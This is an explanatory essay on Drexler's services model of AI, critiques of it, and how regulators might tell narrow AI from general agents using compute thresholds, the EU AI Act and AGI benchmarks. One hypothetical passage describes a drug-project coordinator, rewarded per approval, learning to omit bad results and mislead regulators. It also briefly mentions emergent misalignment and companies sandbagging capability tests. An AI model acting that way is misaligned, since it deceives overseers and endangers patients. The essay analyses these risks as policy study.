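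A system with thousands of services also needs a way to find the right one. Drexler suggests describing each task and each service by a list of numbers, so that similar ones have similar lists. A standard measure of similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a request is (3, 4), one service is (4, 3) and another is (4, −3). All three have a length of 5. The first service scores (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96, and the second scores (12 − 12)/25, or 0, so the request goes to the first. Real systems use lists with far more numbers. The Chinese company Alibaba already used this method to match billions of products and customers. If no service is close enough, the request goes to the services that build new ones.

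Drexler expects AI services to produce many agents with limited jobs, such as self-driving cars. But he sees little practical reason to build one general agent that keeps rewriting itself. People want AI to drive cars, prove theorems and care for patients, and none of these jobs requires every ability. AI services could also speed up AI research, as long as the systems doing the research build new systems instead of altering themselves. Developers could then test each finished system before anyone used it.

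He also has a partial answer to the argument about waiting. He accepts that AI will take over very fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and share trading. But if an AI can make excellent strategic decisions, it can also offer people a list of excellent options. When a plan takes months to carry out, an hour spent choosing it adds very little delay. Advanced chess is evidence against this, because people who chose between a program's good moves eventually did worse than the program would have done alone. But the goal in chess is fixed, whereas in politics or business people also have to decide what they want.

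### Developing a drug with many services

Other researchers had warned that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole of medical research to one agent, because it consists of many different jobs. A simplified drug project might divide the work like this:

| Stage | What AI services do | What people decide |
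|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Search published research for proteins involved in the disease | Which protein to pursue |
| Design | Predict the protein's shape, propose molecules and reject those likely to be toxic | Which molecules to make |
| Laboratory tests | Run equipment and analyse results | Whether to continue or try a new design |
| Clinical trials | Draft plans and watch for side effects | Whether a trial is safe and ethical |
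| Approval | Summarise the evidence | Whether doctors may prescribe the drug |

None of these services can develop a drug alone. The composite system can, because a coordinator passes the results of each stage to the next. The system becomes more general when it can add services it lacks. Suppose the disease affects the brain, and no service can predict whether a molecule will pass from the blood into the brain. The development services could train one to do this using published measurements, and later projects could use it too. With enough new services, the same system could develop a pesticide.

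The services that develop new systems would need much broader abilities than the rest, because they would have to understand any request and judge whether the new system worked. A collection of narrow parts can therefore become fully general only if at least one part is already quite general.

The system becomes more like an agent as people hand over the decisions in the last column. Suppose the services design a set of molecules in one minute and a scientist takes a day to choose between them. Without the scientist, this stage would be about 1,400 times faster. If laboratory tests take nine days and a decision about the results takes one, removing that decision saves only a tenth of the time. A company would probably automate the first decision long before the second. Once the company had automated both, the system would choose molecules, test them and use the results to choose again, which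 would make it an agent, though one with a limited goal.

The risk would be greater if the company gave the coordinator a budget, a memory lasting years and a reward for every approved drug. The coordinator might then learn to leave bad results out of its summaries, or to ask a writing service for arguments that would mislead regulators. The goal of getting drugs approved by any means would come from the way the company had connected and rewarded the services, even though no individual service had that goal.

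Drexler acknowledges that connected services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and thinks systems designed to maximise profit would be especially difficult. In medicine he can rely partly on the law, because many decisions need approval from ethics committees and regulators. Advertising and software have much less legal protection, and companies there can usually act without anyone's permission.

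### Objections to the services model

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One reason is the difficulty of coordinating separate services. While writing his critique, Ngo kept in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed through reading and conversation. The impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays would share such an impression.

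Drexler replies that most large jobs need less sharing than this. A company's chemists and accountants can work together while knowing little about each other's subjects, and companies do things that no individual could. His reply works well for drug development, which companies already divide between departments, but less well for work that depends on one complicated idea. People also specialise partly because nobody has time to learn everything. There is less reason to specialise an AI model that can learn both chemistry and accounting.

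Another objection is that a single model may perform better than a set of services. People building the services have to decide how to divide a task and what information each part should pass on. A network trained on the whole task can find its own way to divide the work, which may be better than any its designers would have chosen. Many services would also need the same reading and reasoning skills, and developing those once takes fewer resources than developing them separately for each service.

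Drexler answers that complex tasks require a division of labour anyway, so a single model only hides it. He cites a translation system that learned to divide its work among thousands of small "expert" networks, which supports his claim that specialisation is efficient. But these experts depend on one another, so developers can't easily test or remove one separately. A single model can therefore get the efficiency of specialisation without the safety advantages of separate services.

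The most serious objection for safety is that somebody could turn a set of services into an agent. For example, they could connect a service that writes long-term plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. With separate services, people can read the plan before anyone acts on it, and use other services to look for flaws. That is an advantage over a single agent whose plans may never appear in readable form. But somebody in a hurry could skip this check, and Gwern's argument about waiting explains why they would be tempted to.

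Ngo also thought the coordinator was a likely source of danger, since it would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans over long periods. The drug project supports this, because most of its generality and agency ended up in the parts that managed the others.

### Intelligence without agency

By 2023, language models had made it easier to imagine a system that was highly intelligent but not an agent. The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares these models to forklifts in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He notes that he is much weaker than a champion strongwoman, but stronger than her if he drives a forklift. In the same way, a person with a language model can be more intelligent than either is alone.

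At the time, developers used most of the computing power for these models to train them to predict the next piece of text. Barak argued that this produced a general problem-solver with no goals of its own, which either a person or an AI agent could use. Developers might make the agent from the same model, with further training or just a written instruction. On this view, most of an agent's intelligence comes from the predictive model it was made from.

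Models gained very broad abilities by learning to predict text that people had written and selected, which counts against Gwern's view that the most intelligent systems would need to choose their own actions and data. But developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, which has greatly improved the models' mathematics and programming, so much of their skill at hard problems seems to come from practice.

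If developers need to add only a little to a predictive model to make an agent, almost anyone with access to a strong model can do it. Barak expected this to produce many agents with competing goals instead of one dominant agent, and said that such a world would be different but not necessarily safer. In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) similarly predicts that the internet will become an ecology of people, AI agents and other programs, in which some people try to make conditions worse for the machines.

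### How the predictions turned out

The language models of 2023 were far more general than Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, but they mostly answered a question and then stopped. This surprised people who expected general intelligence to come with agency. The models' generality surprised Drexler, on the other side of the debate. He later acknowledged that he had expected separate systems for different services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise and write code.

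By 2026 companies were using models of this kind as agents, often in large teams. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A tool that waited for human approval at every step could not have worked that fast. One person spending a minute checking on each agent would have needed 167 hours, nearly twice as long as the whole project.

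The main predictions have fared as follows:

| Prediction | In 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will normally be a tool (Karnofsky) | Mostly right | Wrong for much of the most ambitious work |
| Agents will displace tools because they don't wait for people (Gwern) | Not yet | Increasingly right, though many people still use chatbots as tools |
| The most intelligent systems will learn by acting (Gwern) | Mostly wrong | Partly right |
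| General ability will come from many specialised services (Drexler) | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| AI will do bounded tasks instead of pursuing open-ended goals (Drexler) | Right | Mostly right |
| Developers will build agents on top of predictive models (Barak) | Just beginning | Right |

Companies connected their models to computers and gave them tasks because agents were useful and customers would pay for them. In Armstrong's argument, a tool recommends becoming an agent, but companies didn't need that recommendation.

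Drexler thinks recent events support his approach. In his essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems with many components have become dominant and that most "agentic" work consists of organised tasks, with little independent pursuit of goals. This is a fair description of a team that has to prove one theorem. But the members of such teams are usually copies of one general model with different instructions, whereas Drexler had imagined a variety of specialised services. OpenAI's protein project, which combined a general model with specialised ones, was closer to his idea.

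Using copies of one general agent reduces the coordination problem that Ngo described, because every copy has the same background knowledge and can take over another's work. But it also removes much of the safety that separate services might have provided. A company can stop a composite system from designing molecules by removing the only service that can do it. Removing the copy that was doing this work from a team of general agents wouldn't have the same effect, because any of the others could take over.

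Copies of one model are also worse at checking one another because they tend to share the same weaknesses. Drexler wanted different systems to compete and look for flaws in each other's proposals, and he thought independent checks required diversity. GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly made mistakes on the same few easy questions, which suggests that a second copy would miss many of the first one's errors. Companies can reduce this problem by using models from different developers, or a checker that works in a completely different way. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof went through a checker of that kind, a narrow program that only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones.

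## How could a rule tell a narrow tool from a general agent?

Companies have strong commercial reasons to build general agents, so some researchers want governments to restrict these agents and leave narrow AI alone. Officials would then need a test that works on any system, preferably before its developers finish training it.

### Proposals to restrict general AI

Most proposals rely on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

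Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want very low limits on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. By the researchers' estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale.

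Aguirre proposes a cap 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a second cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. The Keep the Future Human website still gave both figures in June 2026. Below these caps, his rules depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case |
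| Two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Developers of systems strong in all three would also be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that its developers designed and trained it for. A passive system can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification, which means many chatbots wouldn't qualify.

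*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre endorses the plan and describes it as more centralised than his own. It relies on outright bans instead of graduated rules, and would put all the most advanced AI development under a single international body.

### General-purpose models in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks are enough. It also doesn't mention independent action, so it can't separate tools from agents.

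The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a simpler test, which normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Language matters because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The draft had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). In July 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

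The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions to its threshold. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

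Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to delay its rules on high-risk uses. In July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* still gave the threshold for general-purpose models as 10²³ FLOP.

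### Three difficult cases

ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It is large but narrow.

A small chatbot is the opposite. One of the Commission's reference examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is a good estimate of the training compute, here 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A chatbot made from such a model can discuss almost any subject, though often badly.

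The last case is a composite system. Suppose a company combines 30 narrow models, each trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP for a job such as translation, programming or predicting toxicity. Ordinary software chooses which models to use, passes results between them and carries out the final plan. The whole system is general even though no single model is, and it is an agent if nobody has to approve its actions.

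### Compute

A rule based on compute alone would misclassify both of the single models, counting ESM3 as general and the chatbot as narrow. Training ESM3 took 14 times as much compute as training the chatbot, but ESM3 covers only one subject. The Commission's output test correctly excludes ESM3, because it generates proteins instead of language. The chatbot would still count as narrow unless the Commission made an exception, because it falls below the compute threshold. Another of the Commission's reference models has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the chatbot. It is above the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

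The result also depends on which compute officials count. Many small chatbots learn partly by imitating a larger model. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, whereas Aguirre would include it. If the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chatbot would be below the EU's lowest threshold but far above Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. His method better reflects where the chatbot's abilities came from, but it is harder to apply when another company owns the larger model.

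Small amounts of further training are another problem. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training on a few thousand examples can cause emergent misalignment, so a modification far below that limit can make a model much more dangerous.

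Compute is still an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before training and large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Many narrow systems also use very little compute. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

### Range of training data

Officials could instead look at a model's training data. This test classifies both single models correctly, since ESM3 was trained on proteins and the chatbot on general text. It would also correctly classify most specialised products for law or medicine as general, because developers usually build them from general models.

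Broad data doesn't always produce broad abilities, however. A good transcription model needs recordings of people talking about every subject, but it can only write down what they say.

The type of training data may be more useful for identifying a dangerous subject than for measuring generality. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 used ten times that lower amount. The order was stricter with some narrow models than with general ones. Aguirre similarly thinks an expert virology system should face tighter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

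### Number of domains passed

A more direct method is to test a model in many areas and count how many it passes. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They based their test on a descendant of Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. It covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total:

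| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date, but the project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed no newer models in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relied on the original scores.

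Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, because a model could score 90 per cent and still be unable to remember anything new. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the scores. The choice of method matters because, for example, both models would get zero if officials multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them.

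The main difficulty for a law is that the total score mixes breadth with skill. A system with full marks in three abilities and none in the other seven would score 30 per cent, more than GPT-4, which Aguirre gives as an example of strong generality. The small chatbot would probably score lower than GPT-4, so a pass mark of 50 per cent would class it as narrow. Officials could measure breadth better by setting a low pass mark in each ability and counting the passes.

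Such a test would correctly class ESM3 as narrow, since it could attempt almost none of the questions. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency, so a chatbot and an agent made from the same model could get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic or carry out major cyberattacks could arrive before AGI.

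Companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test if a high score led to restrictions. A developer could leave out hearing, for instance, which would lower the score without making the model much less dangerous.

### Ability to learn new tasks

If general intelligence is a capacity to learn, officials should test how well a system handles tasks it has never met. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is one such test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a measure of how well systems cope with novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt.

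ESM3 would fail a learning test, as it should. The small chatbot would probably fail too, although it can already do many kinds of work, so the test can miss a system that is broad because of what it learned during training.

Officials would also have to decide whether they were testing a finished model or the method that produced it. DeepMind's MuZero mastered Go, chess and many video games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Aguirre lists MuZero as strongly general, which is true of the learning method, but each finished network is as narrow as Deep Blue. If retraining counts as learning, almost any neural network can learn something new, so a rule would need to limit how much retraining the test allows.

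### The composite system

The composite is the hardest case because every measure gives a different answer for the parts than for the whole:

| Measure | ESM3 | Small chatbot | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²³ FLOP | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong unless officials add up the parts |
| Compute and type of output | Right | Wrong without an exception | Wrong |
| Range of training data | Right | Right | Wrong unless officials combine the data |
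| Number of domains passed | Right | Depends on the pass mark | Right if examiners test the whole system |
| Learning new tasks | Right | Probably wrong | Wrong unless the system can build new parts |

Each of the 30 models is at half the EU's threshold, but training them all took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 15 times the threshold. Under the treaty, training each one would be legal with approval, even though their total is above the level at which the treaty bans training. Aguirre would add up all the compute that could have affected a particular answer. If an answer depended on three of the models, the total would be only 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An answer would have to depend on 20,000 such models to reach his cap.

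Adding up everything in a system causes the opposite problem. An ordinary phone could then count as a general AI because of all the separate programs on it, and few people would want to regulate it as one.

The EU's AI Act has a gap for systems made entirely of narrow models. It treats models and systems separately (European Commission consultation paper, 2025), and its category for general-purpose systems covers only those built on a general-purpose model.

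Testing the whole system would work better, but examiners would have to let it use all its parts. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give credit for memory that comes from outside tools, because they think such tools hide a model's weaknesses. The forum post *A Bad Definition of AGI* criticises this choice. Excluding tools makes sense when comparing a model with a human mind, but a regulator who wants to know what damage a system could do should leave them on, because the system will have them when it is in use.

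Even this test could come too late. Nobody trains a system combined from separate tools as a single unit, and a customer could assemble one after every part had passed inspection. Rules about use can help because they apply to whole systems. Under draft EU guidance from May 2026, summarised by Mayer Brown, a company that markets a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses must follow the rules for high-risk systems. But this depends on how the company describes the system, and a private user who combines several tools may never publish a description.

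Aguirre doesn't want to ban composites, which he thinks could provide much of the benefit of general AI as long as people can monitor and control them. Under his rules, a composite that is strong in generality and intelligence would move into the strictest permitted tier once it also became autonomous. A company could make it autonomous in an afternoon by removing a human approval step, with no new training for officials to notice. To enforce the distinction, officials would have to check how companies run their systems as well as how they build them.

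This gap matters less for now because most AI agents are built on general-purpose models, which EU law already covers. But strict limits on general models would give companies a reason to try combining narrow ones instead.

### Are imperfect limits worth having?

Critics can fairly object that compute limits go out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk reflected the technology of 2023. Tens of models were about to cross it, and the Commission hadn't promised to change it.

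Strict limits would also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Aguirre thinks the loss might be surprisingly small, and quotes the economist Michael Webb's view that models like GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth. But later general models have solved open mathematical problems and designed working proteins, so stopping at GPT-4 would have meant giving up real benefits.

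Supporters can reply that a rule doesn't need to classify every system correctly to be useful. It can use compute as an easy first check and let developers show that a flagged model is narrow, as the EU guidelines do. A company whose model is wrongly flagged then has to do some paperwork. But a measure that is accurate enough to trigger an inspection may not be accurate enough for a ban, where the same mistake is much more serious. The treaty's general limit would stop anyone from training another ESM3 unless officials made an exception.

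A limit on training compute can also delay a dangerous agent. Aguirre cites a study that found the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Suppose a dangerous agent would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, and the law allows only 10²⁴. If the compute needed for general models fell at the same rate, developers could train the agent within the limit after about five years, because 2.5⁵ is about 100. Progress might be slower if nobody could test new methods on a large scale, or faster if AI did more of the research.

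For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into algorithms that bring superintelligence closer. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because a better algorithm can start as an idea on paper. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find out who was breaking it.
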